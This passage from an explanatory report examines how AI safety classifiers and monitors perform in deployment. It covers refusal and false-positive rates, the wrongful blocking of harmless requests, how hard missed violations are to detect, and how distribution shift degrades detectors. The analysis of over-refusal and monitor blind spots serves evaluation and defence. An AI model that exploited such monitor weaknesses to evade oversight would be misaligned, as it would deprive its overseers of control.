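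It is also unclear how many out-of-domain questions the method would catch at a low false positive rate. It disables neurons in steps of five, so each layer can give only six different scores, and many in-domain questions get the most suspicious one. If 20% of in-domain questions changed their answer at the first step in every layer, no p-value could be below 0.2, and a 5% threshold would flag nothing. The method is slow too, since it may have to generate 18 extra answers to one question.

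### Figures from live systems

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its weapons classifiers. The first three rows below come from the 2025 paper, and the other four from *Constitutional Classifiers++*:

| System | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version | About 1.74% false positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in 5,000 conversations |
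| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 0.073% of traffic refused |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 0.050% |

The prototype's rate was high because its developers prioritized catching attacks. To reduce it, Sharma and colleagues expanded the written description of harmless content that they used to generate training examples, and reset the thresholds. The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of a varied set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic in general, so the overall rate can be much lower than the rate for chemists.

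*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older design in the same comparison. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs in between, but used much less computation. The paper also compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, an almost eightfold difference, but the 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a different set of rules.

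A refusal rate limits the false positive rate but doesn't determine the precision. If the system refuses 50 of every 100,000 exchanges, it can't wrongly refuse more than 50. But if users sought help with weapons in only ten of the 100,000, at least 40 of the 50 refusals would be false.

Alarm rates look higher per session than per exchange because a session can contain many exchanges. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards, which cover more subjects, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. If each message independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, about 5% of 50-message sessions would have at least one.

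Many of those alarms were probably false. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that, in testing, an August update meant to reduce false positives sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model. If the update removed only false alarms, at least about 85% of the earlier ones were false. But the updated detector may also have missed more harmful queries, or Anthropic may have relaxed the rule itself. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a similar change for cybersecurity, with roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users.

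None of these figures measures how many violations the systems miss in real traffic. Misses are much harder to measure than precision, which staff can estimate by reviewing a few hundred alarms. In the example with a 1% base rate, the guard passes about 94,000 responses a day, of which 68 are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 passed responses would contain fewer than one violation on average.

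### When the traffic changes

Error rates can change after launch because users start asking about different things. Anthropic built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. On several hundred synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. But when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events.

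The synthetic test was too small to rule out such errors. The classifier's overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a false positive rate of up to about 4% could still produce no false alarms among them. A second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised the news discussions as harmless, probably because it had context that the first classifier lacked.

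News events also undermine conformal calibration, whose limit holds only while new texts resemble the calibration examples. One way to notice a change is to monitor the detector's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest scores from four safety classifiers with a fixed sample of earlier ones, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*:

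D = maxₛ | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

F(s) is the share of texts that score s or less. If 5% of the reference texts and 30% of recent texts score above 0.5, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced, after about 40 texts on average when it compared the latest 100 scores. However, these changes were much larger than a health chatbot would see in flu season, because they replaced harmless texts with mostly harmful ones. The monitor's own false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed, not whether the detector has become less accurate.

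A detector's average confidence is an even weaker warning sign. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifiers' AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, but their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong answers, 72% had confidence above 0.8.

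Sahoo and colleagues conclude that any update could break a classifier without anyone noticing, but random noise is a poor imitation of an update. When Shire and Kim tested real updates, AUROC hardly changed, although the false positive rate sometimes rose sharply. Running a fixed set of labelled texts through the detector after each update would reveal either problem. Staff also have to label recent texts to find out whether new kinds of traffic have changed the error rates.
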